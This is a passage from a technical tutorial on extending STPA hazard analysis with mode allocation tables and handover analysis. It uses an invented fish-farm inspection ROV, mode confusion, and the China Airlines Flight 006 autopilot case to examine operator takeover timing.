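The analyst also has to decide whether "the whole system" means the whole pilot or a single consultation. During the second stage, the software may issue one patient's prescription while it refers another patient to a physician. If the system is the pilot, both cases belong to the same mode, and referring patients is one of the software's fixed responsibilities. If the system is a single consultation, the referral is a handover, and the stage determines which modes that consultation can enter. Either choice works, but mixing them in one diagram would put the pilot in two modes at once.

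A licensed physician remains the prescriber of record in all three stages, so an analyst could not tell from the name on the prescription which mode the pilot was in.

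## Combining the two, step by step

STPA gives the analyst a list of responsibilities, and a state-transition diagram gives a list of operating modes. To combine them, the analyst writes down who holds each responsibility in each mode, then checks what happens to every responsibility when the mode changes.

Yang, Utne, Sandøy and colleagues (2020), in *A systems-theoretic approach to hazard identification of marine systems with dynamic autonomy*, extended STPA to include unsafe transitions between levels of autonomy. They were concerned that existing risk analyses paid too little attention to these transitions, which marine systems make during operation because conditions at sea change quickly and the tasks are complex. They tried the extended method on a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), an underwater robot that a pilot controls from the surface through a cable, or tether. The ROV had four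 operating modes.

They report three results:

- The method helps to communicate how responsibilities shift between the operator and the controller. It specifies who holds what in each mode, and how each party must update its process model for the transition to succeed.
- It makes safety constraints more concrete, which helps to improve both the design and the operating procedures.
- It identifies the events that trigger mode changes, so analysts can deal with the effects of the environment systematically.

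The third, less obvious result is that an analyst who looks for the trigger of every mode change also has to examine the vehicle's surroundings, because many changes start with something outside the vehicle, such as a strong current or murky water. All three results concern what an analyst gets from the method. One illustrative case can't establish that the method finds more hazards than ordinary STPA or prevents accidents.

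Other researchers have extended STPA for similar reasons. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat studied driverless quarry haulers in *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*. A central server runs the fleet, but a worker can take over a single hauler by remote control. They argue that STPA examines one control action at a time, so it misses hazards from combinations of actions or changes of state, and they add Petri nets to catch these. Kopeikin looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority among several controllers in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024). For one operator and one autonomous controller, a diagram and a table are a simpler start.

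### The procedure

The eight steps below combine STPA, the state-transition diagram and the ideas in the 2020 study. They are not that study's own procedure.

| Step | What the analyst produces |
|---|---|
| 1. Hazards and constraints | A list of what must not happen to the whole system, whatever the mode |
| 2. Responsibilities | What somebody must do so that the constraints hold, without yet saying who |
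| 3. Modes and events | A state-transition diagram and its transition rule |
| 4. Allocation table | The holder of each responsibility in each mode |
| 5. Control structures | One diagram per mode, showing only the commands and feedback in use |
| 6. Process models | What each party must know at each handover |
| 7. Unsafe mode changes | The ways in which each mode change could lead to a hazard |
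| 8. Refined constraints | Rules for a particular controller in a particular mode or mode change |

The second step departs slightly from the STPA handbook, in which Leveson and Thomas assign responsibilities to particular controllers as they write them. "The control unit pulses the brakes in a skid" already names the responsible controller. In a system that changes modes, that controller may vary, so the analyst should write "pulse the brakes in a skid" and name the controller in the fourth step.

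The order of the first two steps also matters. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues identify the controllers' responsibilities while describing the system, before they list the hazards. This is convenient when a design already exists, but an analyst who starts from the existing controllers will tend to list only the jobs they already do. Starting from the hazards makes it easier to notice a job that no controller does.

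### An illustrative vehicle at a fish farm

The following example uses an invented ROV that inspects the net of a salmon farm, though the setting and most of the modes come from published work.

*Aquaculture field robotics* (Amundsen, Xanthidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of ROVs in fish farms. A typical farm can have more than ten net cages, each 50 meters across and 30 meters deep and holding up to 200,000 fish. ROVs have been replacing divers in these cages, and their most important job is probably to look for holes through which fish could escape. Pilots usually keep the ROV inside the cage because the mooring lines outside could catch the tether. They have to steer, manage the tether, watch the video for damage and remember which parts of the net they have covered, all at once.

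Three of the example's modes come from Yang, Utne and Thieme (2018), in *A Review of Hazard Identification Techniques for Autonomous Operations in Norwegian Aquaculture*:

- In manual mode, the pilot steers with a joystick.
- In position holding, software keeps the vehicle at a chosen point and corrects for waves and currents.
- In net following, software steers the vehicle along the net while the pilot supervises.

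The fourth mode, fallback, is an addition. The vehicle enters it when the software can no longer estimate the vehicle's position, and the software then holds only depth and heading.

Net following is not yet routine. Amundsen and colleagues tested it at full-scale farms, but reported in 2024 that ordinary operations had no automatic control beyond holding depth and heading. Development continues. *AquaChat* (2025), for example, uses a large language model to guide an ROV during net inspections.

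### Steps one and two: from hazards to responsibilities

The losses in the example are escaped fish, a damaged or lost vehicle, and injured or stressed fish. They could happen if the vehicle comes too close to the net or the tether catches on something. Inverting these two hazards gives two constraints. The vehicle must keep a minimum distance from the net, and the tether must stay clear of the net, the ropes and the vehicle's thrusters.

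Five responsibilities follow:

- **R1:** Stay clear of the net.
- **R2:** Hold the position or track.
- **R3:** Keep the tether clear.
- **R4:** Judge whether the position estimate is good enough to steer by.
- **R5:** Decide on mode changes.

R1 and R2 look alike, but they differ because a fish-farm net moves. Yang, Utne and Thieme cite measurements in which a current of half a meter per second reduced a cage's volume by 20%. A vehicle could therefore hold its position while the net moved toward it, meeting R2 but violating R1. An analyst who listed only a single responsibility called "control the position" could easily miss this.

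This list is only an example and is incomplete. An inspection that overlooks a hole can also let fish escape, so a full analysis would need a responsibility for covering the whole net. Amundsen and colleagues describe a system that was supposed to cover the net in a back-and-forth pattern and change direction by itself. It worked in simulation, but in the field, errors in its estimate of the angle around the cage left parts of the net uninspected.

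### Step three: modes and events

The modes in the vehicle's software may not match the operating modes, which differ in who holds each responsibility. ArduPilot's *Sub Modes*, part of the documentation for an open-source underwater autopilot, lists eleven software modes. In "manual" the software does not stabilize the vehicle, and in "stabilize" it helps to keep the vehicle level. The operator would hold all five responsibilities in both, so they count as one operating mode here.

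Sometimes the analyst has to split a mode instead. Yang, Utne and Thieme include automatic depth and automatic heading under position holding. But VideoRay, an ROV maker, warns in *Station Keeping* that each of its automatic modes maintains only its own parameter, so a vehicle holding only depth and heading can still drift sideways if a current or the tether pulls it. Because this changes who holds R2, the example treats holding depth and heading as a separate mode.

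The analyst then needs the events that trigger mode changes. On a forum run by the ROV maker Blue Robotics, lamhung81 asked for a diagram of how ArduPilot's underwater software switches between modes. According to the reply, no such diagram existed, but three events could change the mode: the pilot presses a joystick button, the ground station sends a command, or a failsafe (an automatic response to a fault) switches it. An analyst would therefore have to draw the diagram from the documentation and the code.

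For the illustrative vehicle, four events are enough. Each cell in the table below gives the mode that follows the event.

| Event | From manual | From position holding | From net following | From fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator takes the joystick | Manual | Manual | Manual | Manual |
| Operator selects position holding, estimate good | Position holding | Position holding | Position holding | Position holding |
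| Operator selects net following, estimate good | Manual | Net following | Net following | Fallback |
| Position estimate fails | Manual | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |

Both automatic modes rely on the same position estimate, which the software computes from several sensors. If the estimate is bad, requesting either mode leaves the current mode unchanged. The operator can start net following only from position holding, which gives the software time to settle before the vehicle approaches the net. This design allows nine of the twelve possible one-way changes between the four modes.

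Someone has to decide what counts as failure in the event "position estimate fails." ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes one rule. The software rates its uncertainty about the compass, position and velocity, and the failsafe triggers when two of the three ratings stay above a threshold for one second. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, which an abrupt maneuver may set off, but a vehicle with a faulty compass will then travel further before the software reacts.

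The right setting also depends on where the vehicle is working. Many ROVs measure their speed with a Doppler sensor, which bounces sound off the seabed. According to VideoRay's *Pilot Display Information*, automatic positioning can drop into standby when this sensor loses the seabed. Inside a net cage, the sensor would never find the seabed because the fish and the net block the sound. Amundsen and colleagues solved this by pointing the sensor forward, at the net. Fish swimming in between then interrupted the signal, usually briefly. A designer would want to ignore these short interruptions, although the vehicle may drift during each one. An analyst finds environmental effects like these by looking for triggering events.

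### Step four: the allocation table

With the responsibilities and the modes in place, the analyst can fill in the allocation table. "Controller" means the autonomous controller.

| Responsibility | Manual | Position holding | Net following | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: Stay clear of the net | Operator | Operator | Controller | **Nobody until the operator takes over** |
| R2: Hold the position or track | Operator | Controller | Controller | Controller for depth and heading; nobody for horizontal position |
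| R3: Keep the tether clear | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| R4: Judge the position estimate | Operator | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| R5: Decide on mode changes | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |

In position holding, the software keeps the vehicle at a fixed point but does not track the moving net, so R1 stays with the operator. Net following is the only mode in which the software has to maintain the vehicle's distance from the net.

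A hazard can still arise under R3, even though its row never changes. An operator who has handed over the steering still has to mind the tether, but may feel that there is little left to do. Amundsen and colleagues had one entanglement in their field work, when the current suddenly strengthened while the ROV was briefly unsupervised.

In the R4 row, the software keeps checking the estimate during fallback to detect when the automatic modes are available again. ArduPilot similarly blocks the modes that need a position after its failsafe triggers, until the fault clears. The illustrative vehicle also runs a single check when the operator asks to leave manual mode, but this is separate from R4, which is the continuing job of judging the estimate while somebody is steering by it.

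R5 belongs to the operator throughout. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) distinguishes authority that shifts while a team is working from structural limits on authority, including a human's power to override or shut down the robot. R5 is structural in this design. It covers the changes that somebody decides on during the inspection, so it doesn't include the automatic drop into fallback. The designers chose that change in advance, and the software carries it out as part of R4, because it has to stop steering by its estimate when it detects that the estimate is unusable.

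Yang, Utne and Thieme's review contains an earlier, related table. For each mode, it lists who perceives the situation, who comprehends it and who projects what will happen next. In position holding, the sensors and software perceive and comprehend, and the pilot projects. This is useful for studying the pilot's workload and attention. But the table divides up information processing rather than the enforcement of constraints, so it doesn't show who must keep the vehicle off the net.

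Each cell can have one of four entries: the operator, the controller, both or nobody. If the entry is "both", the analyst must specify whose command takes priority, and if it is "nobody", the analyst must explain why. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, apply the same logic to individual control actions. If each of two controllers can give or withhold each of two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the analyst looks for contexts in which each would be unsafe. The first combination on their list is the one in which neither controller acts. Their method is more detailed than an allocation table, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that they developed an algorithm to manage it.

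### Step five: one control structure for each mode

A single control structure can't show a mode change, so the analyst draws one for each mode, as Yang, Utne and Thieme did for their three modes. They recommend analyzing each mode by itself first and then all the modes together, to find hazards from interactions between modes.

| Mode | What the operator commands | What the software works out |
|---|---|---|
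| Manual | The force and direction of movement | How fast each thruster should turn |
| Position holding | A depth or a set of waypoints | The vehicle's position, and the forces that will keep it on target |
| Net following | A mission, such as "inspect half of the net wall" | The route, the waypoints, the vehicle's position and the forces |
| Fallback | No movement until the operator takes over | The forces that will hold depth and heading |

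The first three rows simplify the diagrams in the 2018 review, and the fourth belongs to the illustrative design. Even in manual mode, some software divides the pilot's command among the thrusters. It does not count as an autonomous controller in that mode because it moves the vehicle only when the pilot gives a command.

In fallback, the controller can still drive the thrusters but has no usable feedback about the distance to the net. The operator has a camera that may show the net and a joystick that could move the vehicle away from it, but the design does not require the operator to be watching at that moment, and nobody has told them to act.

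### Steps six and seven: comparing the columns

Next, the analyst compares the old mode's column with the new mode's column for each of the nine permitted mode changes.

| Mode change | What happens to the responsibilities | Handover? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to position holding | R2 and R4 pass to the controller | Yes |
| Position holding to manual | R2 and R4 pass to the operator | Yes |
| Position holding to net following | R1 passes to the controller | Yes |
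| Net following to position holding | R1 passes to the operator | Yes |
| Net following to manual | R1, R2 and R4 pass to the operator | Yes |
| Position holding to fallback | The operator's R1 lapses, and so does part of the controller's R2 | No |
| Net following to fallback | The controller's R1 lapses, and so does part of its R2 | No |
| Fallback to position holding | The operator takes on R1, and the controller regains all of R2 | No |
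| Fallback to manual | The operator takes on R1 and all of R2, and R4 passes from the controller | Yes |

For every handover, the analyst identifies what the new holder must know. For example, when R1 passes to the operator, the operator must know how far away the net is, among other things. The analyst also treats each mode change as a control action and looks for contexts in which making it, omitting it or mistiming it would lead to a hazard.

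A pilot who is supervising net following can override its waypoints, which in Yang, Utne and Thieme's design switches the vehicle to position holding. The software is still steering, so the pilot may think little has changed. But R1 has passed to the pilot, who must now keep the vehicle off the net. A designer could reduce this risk by having the pilot confirm the change.

When the mode changes from net following to fallback, the controller drops R1 and nobody takes it over, so the change is not a handover. An analyst who checked only handovers would miss the most important mode change in this design. The sixth step should cover every change that alters a cell in the allocation table, even when nobody receives the responsibility.

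### The gap in fallback

Suppose the vehicle is following the net from three meters away. A dense school of fish blocks its sensors, the software marks the position estimate as unusable, and the vehicle enters fallback. The software holds depth and heading as designed, but a current carries the vehicle sideways or forward into the net.

The same gap exists when the vehicle enters fallback from position holding, but it is less likely to cause harm. The operator was already responsible for watching the net and would probably keep watching out of habit, although nothing in the design requires it.

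How much time the operator has depends on the distance to the net, *d*, and the speed at which the vehicle drifts toward it, *v*. The operator can prevent a collision only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(warn) + *t*(take over) < *d* / *v*

The three times on the left are how long the software takes to detect the failure, how long the warning takes to reach the operator, and how long the operator takes to understand the situation and move the vehicle away. This is Rødseth and Wennersberg's timing condition, applied to a drifting vehicle.

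If the vehicle is three meters from the net and drifts straight toward it at half a meter per second, it reaches the net in six seconds. Detection under ArduPilot's rule takes at least one second, which leaves at most five for everything else. In the experiments that Rødseth and Wennersberg cite, car drivers needed about seven seconds to take over. An ROV pilot may be faster or slower than a car driver, but a designer would have no good reason to assume that five seconds is enough.

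If a warning were lost, the vehicle would drift much farther. *Safety Setup Page (Failsafes)*, an undated guide to ArduPilot's underwater software, says that the vehicle repeats its failsafe warnings every 20 to 30 seconds and can't immediately resend a lost one. In 20 seconds, the vehicle would drift ten meters.

Keeping the vehicle further from the net would leave more time for detection and takeover, but more fish would interrupt the Doppler sensor's signal. With one second for detection and seven for the takeover, the vehicle would need to stay more than four meters away. In the trials that Amundsen and colleagues describe, the sensor's view of the net was largely free of fish only within about three meters, so at four meters the vehicle would probably enter fallback more often.

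Real software has a similar fallback. One failsafe action in the same guide puts the vehicle into position hold, or into depth hold if it can't establish its position. The user chooses which faults trigger this action. ArduPilot's page lists different options for a failed position estimate: do nothing, send a warning message or switch off the thrusters. The default is to do nothing, although the vehicle still sounds an alarm, and the pilot can then take control in a manual mode.

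With that default, the vehicle stays in automatic mode with an estimate that the software has classified as unreliable. The allocation table would have no empty cells, because the controller would still hold R2. A table without gaps can therefore describe a dangerous design, so the analyst also has to check whether each holder still has the feedback it needs.

Baumgart and colleagues found a comparable gap at the quarry. When a worker asks to control a hauler remotely, the server sends the hauler a command that releases it from the fleet. If the server sends this command by mistake, the hauler switches to remote control and may keep moving with nobody controlling it. They found this with ordinary STPA, by considering what would happen if the command were given when it shouldn't be, so an allocation table is not the only way to find such a gap. The table's advantage is that it has a cell for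 R1 in fallback whether or not the analyst has thought of that situation, and somebody has to write a name in it.

### Step eight: closing the gap

The original constraint does not name anyone to keep the vehicle away from the net in fallback. A refined constraint does:

> When the position estimate fails, the controller must keep the vehicle at least the minimum distance from the net until the operator has confirmed taking over.

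The word "confirmed" matters because if the controller's responsibility ended when it sent the warning, the gap would reappear whenever the operator missed the message. The constraint doesn't specify how engineers should meet it. Leveson and Thomas advise against specifying a solution in an early constraint, because the analyst may then overlook a better one.

The controller can't meet this constraint just by holding depth and heading. It needs another way to stay clear of the net, and there are at least two candidates.

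One option is a separate sensor that measures the distance to the net without the failed estimate. Amundsen and colleagues found that a forward-looking multibeam sonar coped better with passing fish than the Doppler sensor, because it returns many more points and the software can discard the bad ones. But both instruments use sound, so a dense enough school might obstruct both at once. The analyst would have to examine this as a loss scenario before relying on the sonar.

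The other option is to back away. If the vehicle was facing the net when the estimate failed, the software still has its heading and can reverse it for a few seconds without a position estimate. This is simple to do, but the vehicle might reverse into its own tether, which the operator is responsible for under R3, or into fish or equipment that its forward sensors can't detect. Reversing also would not help if the current were stronger than the thrusters.

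Suppose the designers choose the sonar. They also need a constraint on entering the automatic modes:

> The controller must not start position holding or net following unless the separate distance sensor is working.

Without this rule, the vehicle could begin an inspection with no means of meeting the first constraint. The rule becomes an additional guard on the arrows into both modes. Because a guard applies only when the mode changes, the designers must also decide what happens if the sonar fails partway through an inspection. The simplest answer may be for the software to move the vehicle away from the net while the position estimate still works, and call the operator.

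With the new constraints, the R1 cell for fallback reads "controller until the operator takes over", which changes the comparison of the columns. When the vehicle drops from net following to fallback, R1 now stays with the controller. But when it drops from position holding to fallback, R1 passes from the operator to the controller, and it passes back if the operator selects position holding again. Neither change was a handover before. The operator could return to position holding and wrongly assume that the sonar is still keeping the vehicle off the net, so the analyst has to repeat the sixth and seventh steps for both changes.

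## What each party must know at a handover

A handover changes who holds a responsibility, but the new holder's beliefs may not change with it. An operator who thinks the sonar is still keeping the fish-farm vehicle off the net has no reason to watch the distance. For each handover, the analyst therefore lists what the new holder must know, which feedback supplies it, and what happens if the new holder's belief is false.

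### Six things to know

In Leveson and Thomas's account, a human controller has mental models of the environment, the automation, the controlled process and the other controllers. Software must track the process, the other controllers, its own operating mode and, in some newer systems, the state of the human, such as whether a driver is drowsy. For a handover, it helps to regroup this information into six items. Two of them, the commands still in effect and the limits of the equipment, are easy to overlook when they are included under a broader heading.

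| Item | What an operator taking over must know | What an autonomous controller taking over must know |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Which mode the system is in, and what the software has stopped doing | Which mode it is in, and whose commands to follow |
| State of the process | Position and speed, and how they are changing | The same, from current measurements and not start-up values |
| Surroundings | Obstacles, weather, currents | The same, and whether it was designed for these conditions |
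| Commands still in effect | What the software was commanding, and which of those commands end at the handover | Targets the operator has set, and orders that nobody has carried out yet |
| Limits of the equipment | How much thrust, steering or braking is left, and what has failed | The same, including which of its own sensors it can rely on |
| The other party | What the software has registered, and what it will do next | Whether the operator knows that the software is in control, and what the operator intends |

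Leveson and Thomas describe a case that shows why old commands matter. On a military aircraft, a maintenance worker set a mechanical interlock to stop the bomb bay door from closing while he was in its path. People in the cockpit then commanded the door to close, but it didn't move. When the worker released the interlock several hours later, the door closed in response to the old command and killed him.

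Software can also take over with incorrect information about the current situation. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, starts with values that suit an aircraft on the ground, but pilots can restart it in flight, when those values may be wrong.

The timing of the feedback matters as well as its content. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) says that a supervisor who may have to take control needs current or immediately available feedback about whatever the automation is monitoring. Otherwise, the supervisor starts gathering that information only after taking control.

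Montes also warns that people rely on feedback nobody designed. A copilot may follow what the pilot is doing by watching the pilot's hands move the control yoke. If an upgrade replaces the linked yokes with electronic controls that don't move together, the copilot loses that information, and the designers may never have known that anyone used it. An analyst listing the feedback for a handover should therefore ask operators where they actually look.

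### From net following to manual

In this invented handover, the vehicle is following the net from one meter away when a thruster jams. The remaining thrusters could still move it to safety, but the net-following software can't steer with one missing, so it sounds an alarm. The operator takes the joystick, which puts the vehicle in manual mode. The operator is then responsible for staying clear of the net, holding the track and judging the position estimate.

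| Belief the operator needs | Feedback that supplies it | What happens if the belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Mode:** the vehicle is in manual, and the software no longer keeps it off the net | A mode display driven by the vehicle's actual mode, with a tone when it changes | The operator lets go of the joystick to study the video, and the vehicle drifts into the net |
| **State:** the net is one meter away and getting closer | The separate sonar; the camera | The operator expects to have more time and acts too late |
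| **State:** the position on the screen may be wrong | A rating of the estimate's quality beside the position | The operator steers by the map and hits the net |
| **Surroundings:** a current is pushing the vehicle toward the net | A drift arrow; particles moving past the camera | The operator backs away too gently |
| **Commands:** the software was using thrust to resist the current, and that thrust has now ended | The output of each thruster, before and after the change | The vehicle surges toward the net at the moment of takeover |
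| **Limits:** one thruster has jammed | An alarm that identifies the thruster | The operator tries to move sideways, and the vehicle turns instead |
| **Other party:** the software has registered the takeover and will not resume by itself | A message confirming that the operator has control | The operator waits for the software to help, and nobody steers |

An analyst is most likely to miss the row on commands. Before the handover, the software might be holding the vehicle almost still in front of the net by working against the current. On the video, this looks as if no action is needed, but if the operator takes the joystick and leaves it centered, the software's correction for the current stops.

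The operator also needs to know about responsibilities that don't transfer. Keeping the tether clear was the operator's job before the alarm and still is, but reversing away from the net suddenly makes the tether's position important.

The software must also correctly track who is in control. Suppose somebody leans on the joystick by accident. The software registers a takeover and stops steering, but the operator does not know that anything has changed. Each party then treats the other as being in control. A designer could prevent this by requiring a deliberate action, such as holding a button, though that would make every genuine takeover slower.

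### Mode confusion

Leveson and Thomas use the term mode confusion for a controller's false belief about which mode a system is in. The lane-centering owners who thought the software stayed on while they steered would experience mode confusion whenever they nudged the wheel. Mode confusion would also occur if TCAS restarted in flight and treated the aircraft as being on the ground.

An operating mode can depend on several kinds of mode at once. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the mode of the controlled process (for an aircraft, cruising or landing), the mode of the automation (working normally, handling a fault or shut down), the supervisory mode (who is giving the automation commands) and the display mode (what kind of information is on the screen).

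One event can also change two modes at once. On Air France Flight 447, ice blocked a probe that the aircraft used to measure its speed, and the autopilot shut itself off. The electronic flight controls kept working, but switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. A pilot who noticed only that the autopilot was off would still expect the flight controls to prevent a stall.

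Display modes are a particular problem when one person relieves another. In an example from Montes, a worker changes a display's settings and forgets to reset them before handing over, so the next worker misreads the display. This can happen even when both workers know which mode the machine is in.

Leveson and Thomas point out that people who give a machine a command also tend to update their mental model, without noticing, as if the machine had already carried it out. But the automation may have blocked the command as unsafe or impossible. Engineers can check software for this mistake, but it is harder to prevent in people.

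A poorly chosen indicator makes the problem worse. Montes distinguishes feedback about what a person has commanded from feedback about what the process has done. A button that clicks or lights up when pressed gives only the first kind. In an older car, turning and removing the key was good evidence that the engine had stopped, but the driver of a quiet electric car might take the key and walk away with the motor still on. For the same reason, the mode display in the underwater example has to take its signal from the vehicle, not the joystick.

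### Extending STPA for human controllers

In basic STPA, analysts check whether a controller's process model is wrong, but the method gives them limited help in working out why a person came to believe something false. Several researchers have tried to provide that help, three of them in theses that Leveson supervised at MIT.

Thornberry (2014), in *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, added two categories of cause, for a total of five. The first is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, since an operator may not notice or understand a signal shown on the screen. The second is inappropriate "affordance" of action, a term from ecological psychology for the possibilities for action that people perceive. Thornberry reworked an existing analysis of a proposed airspace maneuver and found additional causes. This is encouraging, although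 a second look at any analysis might find new causes even without the extra categories.

Montes built on this work and divided the process model into behavior, mode and motive. Motives include the controller's understanding of the whole system's purpose, and personal aims that the designers didn't plan for, such as a pilot's wish to get home early. Motives matter at a handover because two parties can agree on every fact about the process and still have different goals for it.

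France (2017) wanted a method that engineers without training in human factors could use. With her extension, Engineering for Humans, an analyst examines how the operator chose an action, what the operator believed, and how those beliefs formed. The method divides the beliefs into those about the state of the process (including its modes), the behavior of the process, and the environment.

*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a joint project of MIT and General Motors, describes an unsafe control action in which the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer fails to react to an obstacle.

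| Part of the mental model | False belief |
|---|---|
| Process state | The parking system is on, when it is really off |
| Process behavior | The system is reacting properly and will brake by itself |
| Environment | There is no obstacle, or there is one but it is not in the car's path |

The analyst then asks how each belief arose. If the system switched itself off, the driver may have missed the change or noticed it without understanding it. A louder chime might solve the first problem but would do little for the second.

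Green and colleagues also consider a driver who knows that the system is on, that an obstacle is in the way and that the car hasn't reacted, yet still doesn't brake. Perhaps the driver doesn't know that the brake pedal works during automated parking, tries to switch the system off instead, or is waiting a moment longer for it to act. Feedback about the obstacle would not help in any of these cases, so the analyst has to look at which actions the driver thinks are available.

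Another useful idea in their method is that a person can know that they don't know something. A driver who believes the path is clear will carry on, but one who is unsure whether there is a pedestrian may stop and check. At a handover, if the software has lost track of the distance to the net, it is therefore safer to display a blank or a question mark than the last good reading.

The project compared four parking systems, from one that only steered to one that also braked, changed gear, accelerated and watched for obstacles. The number of unsafe control actions for the computer rose from 5 in the simplest system to 28 in the most automated, while the number for the driver hardly changed, from 42 to 44. These counts don't measure how dangerous each car is, but they give reason to doubt that automating a task removes the driver from the hazard analysis.

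France's three parts have a weakness when control is shared. *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) lists her prompts, with the beliefs and actions of other controllers under "environment", along with the weather. The other controller is one of the two parties to a handover, so the tables above give it its own row.

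Phillips and colleagues used the prompts to study truck drivers at a Dutch port who ignored signs diverting them from closed terminals. They identified 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios, then designed 29 measures to address them. They also came to think that France's three questions overlap, because people's beliefs affect what they choose to do, and people act to find things out. For example, a driver may head for a closed terminal to check whether it is closed.

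An operator who is unsure which mode is active may change it while trying to find out. For example, a driver might turn the wheel slightly to feel whether lane centering resists, and in some of the cars in Mueller and colleagues' survey, that would have switched lane centering off. An analyst should check whether the natural way to test for a mode also changes it.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific after an engine lost power. In the short version Thomas teaches in *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, the autopilot compensated for the engine until it reached its limits, without notifying the pilots. When they noticed a slight turn and disengaged the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft immediately dived.

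The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) supports the outline but differs in ways that matter for the analysis. The autopilot hid how much control it was applying to keep the wings level, but it did not hide the engine problem. The flight engineer saw that the outer engine on the right wing wasn't responding and told the captain that it had flamed out.

With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to yaw and roll to the right. The rudder is the efficient way to counter this, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. The flight recorder shows that as the aircraft slowed, the autopilot turned the control wheel further and further to the left until it could turn it no further.

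| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 33 seconds before the limit | About 20° left | 3° left |
| Autopilot reaches its limit | 22.9° left | About 3° left |
| 15 seconds after | At the limit | Level |
| 50 seconds after | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 67 seconds after | 20° left | 64° right |

Over the next three or four seconds the wheel returned to center, which fits the captain's account of disengaging the autopilot. By then the aircraft was banked steeply, although the first officer remembered the bank as slight. The captain disengaged the autopilot because he was worried about the falling airspeed and wanted to lower the nose faster than the autopilot would, not because of the turn.

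Set against the six items, the captain's knowledge was good in places. He knew the mode, since he had just changed the autopilot's settings himself, and he knew about the engine and the airspeed. So this was not mode confusion, and a better mode display would not have saved the situation. He was missing three other beliefs:

- **State of the process:** the aircraft was already banking steeply to the right.
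- **Commands still in effect:** the autopilot was holding the wheel more than 20° to the left, and that correction would end when he disengaged it.
- **Limits of the equipment:** the autopilot had no more roll control to give, and the aircraft needed rudder.

Boeing trained pilots to add thrust and trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centered, and only then disengage the autopilot. That procedure removes the hidden correction before the handover, so the pilot doesn't need to know how large it was. The captain applied no rudder before he lost control.

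After the takeover, the crew rejected correct feedback. The aircraft rolled through a full circle and entered cloud. All three attitude displays (the captain's, the first officer's and the standby) looked the same and showed no fault, but the crew thought the displays had malfunctioned. The NTSB concluded that the crew were probably disoriented. The captain regained control only when the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

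The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot contributing. Thomas asks whether it was pilot error or "clumsy automation". The recorder data are consistent with both. The captain's display showed the bank, and the wheel in front of him had turned well to the left. But he had to look for these signs while dealing with an engine problem and falling airspeed, after almost ten hours in which the crew had mostly watched the automation fly. An alarm when the autopilot neared its limit would have alerted him without his having to check.

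The captain could also have divided the work differently. The first officer was qualified to fly the aircraft or help with the engine, but the captain asked him only to radio for a lower altitude. Nobody was assigned to watch the wings while the captain was busy.

### How much time a handover needs

The NTSB noted that a pilot who detects a problem still needs time to change from monitoring to controlling, and that the aircraft can move further from stable flight in the meantime. The timing condition for a vehicle drifting in fallback applies to any handover that the software requests. Here it has the takeover time split into two parts:

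*t*(alert) + *t*(model) + *t*(act) < *t*(hazard)

The alert delay, *t*(alert), is the time needed to detect the problem and warn the operator. The takeover consists of *t*(model), the time the operator needs to rebuild a mental model good enough to act on, and *t*(act), the time needed to move the joystick and for the vehicle to respond. The time to the hazard, *t*(hazard), runs from the start of the problem.

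Suppose the vehicle with the jammed thruster drifts toward the net at 0.2 meters per second. The response takes six seconds: one for the alert, four for the operator to rebuild the mental model, and one for actuation. From 1.0 meter away, the vehicle reaches the net in five seconds, so the operator is one second too late. From 1.5 meters, it takes 7.5 seconds, which leaves 1.5 seconds to spare. At 1.2 meters, the drift time equals the response time.

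That margin is smaller than it looks because the hazard in this example is coming too close to the net, which happens before contact. If the minimum safe distance is half a meter, a vehicle that starts 1.5 meters away can drift only one meter, and the time available is back to five seconds. To keep any margin, it would have to start more than 1.7 meters away. A stronger current also reduces the margin. Even if touching the net is the only concern, a drift faster than 0.25 meters per second uses up the whole margin from 1.5 meters away.

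Splitting the total into three parts shows a designer where to save time. On Flight 006, 50 seconds passed between the autopilot reaching its limit and the bank reaching 23°. That would probably have been long enough for the captain to understand the situation and apply rudder, but no alert prompted him to start, so training him to react faster would not have addressed the problem.

The middle term is the hardest to measure. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reviewed 25 studies of how long drivers took to respond to takeover requests, and ran a simulator experiment. Their 26 drivers either monitored an automated car or read until they were asked to take back control, with no emergency. They took from about 2 to about 26 seconds. Drivers facing an obstacle would presumably be quicker, but Eriksson and Stanton mainly objected to designing around an average. A request timed for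 the typical driver comes too late for slower ones, and a worst-case method like STPA has to include them.

Takeover experiments also commonly measure the time until the driver first steers, brakes or switches the automation off. The driver can do this well before having an accurate mental model. The captain of Flight 006 took manual control as soon as he decided to, without knowing how far the aircraft had rolled. An analyst who uses a takeover time from an experiment should check whether it includes the time needed to form an accurate mental model, and add time if it doesn't.

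*t*(model) varies between handovers because it depends on how many of the six items the operator already knows. An operator who has been watching the sonar and the thruster output during net following may need to learn only which thruster has jammed, whereas one who has been writing up the inspection notes must first find out where the net is.

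## How a change of mode becomes unsafe

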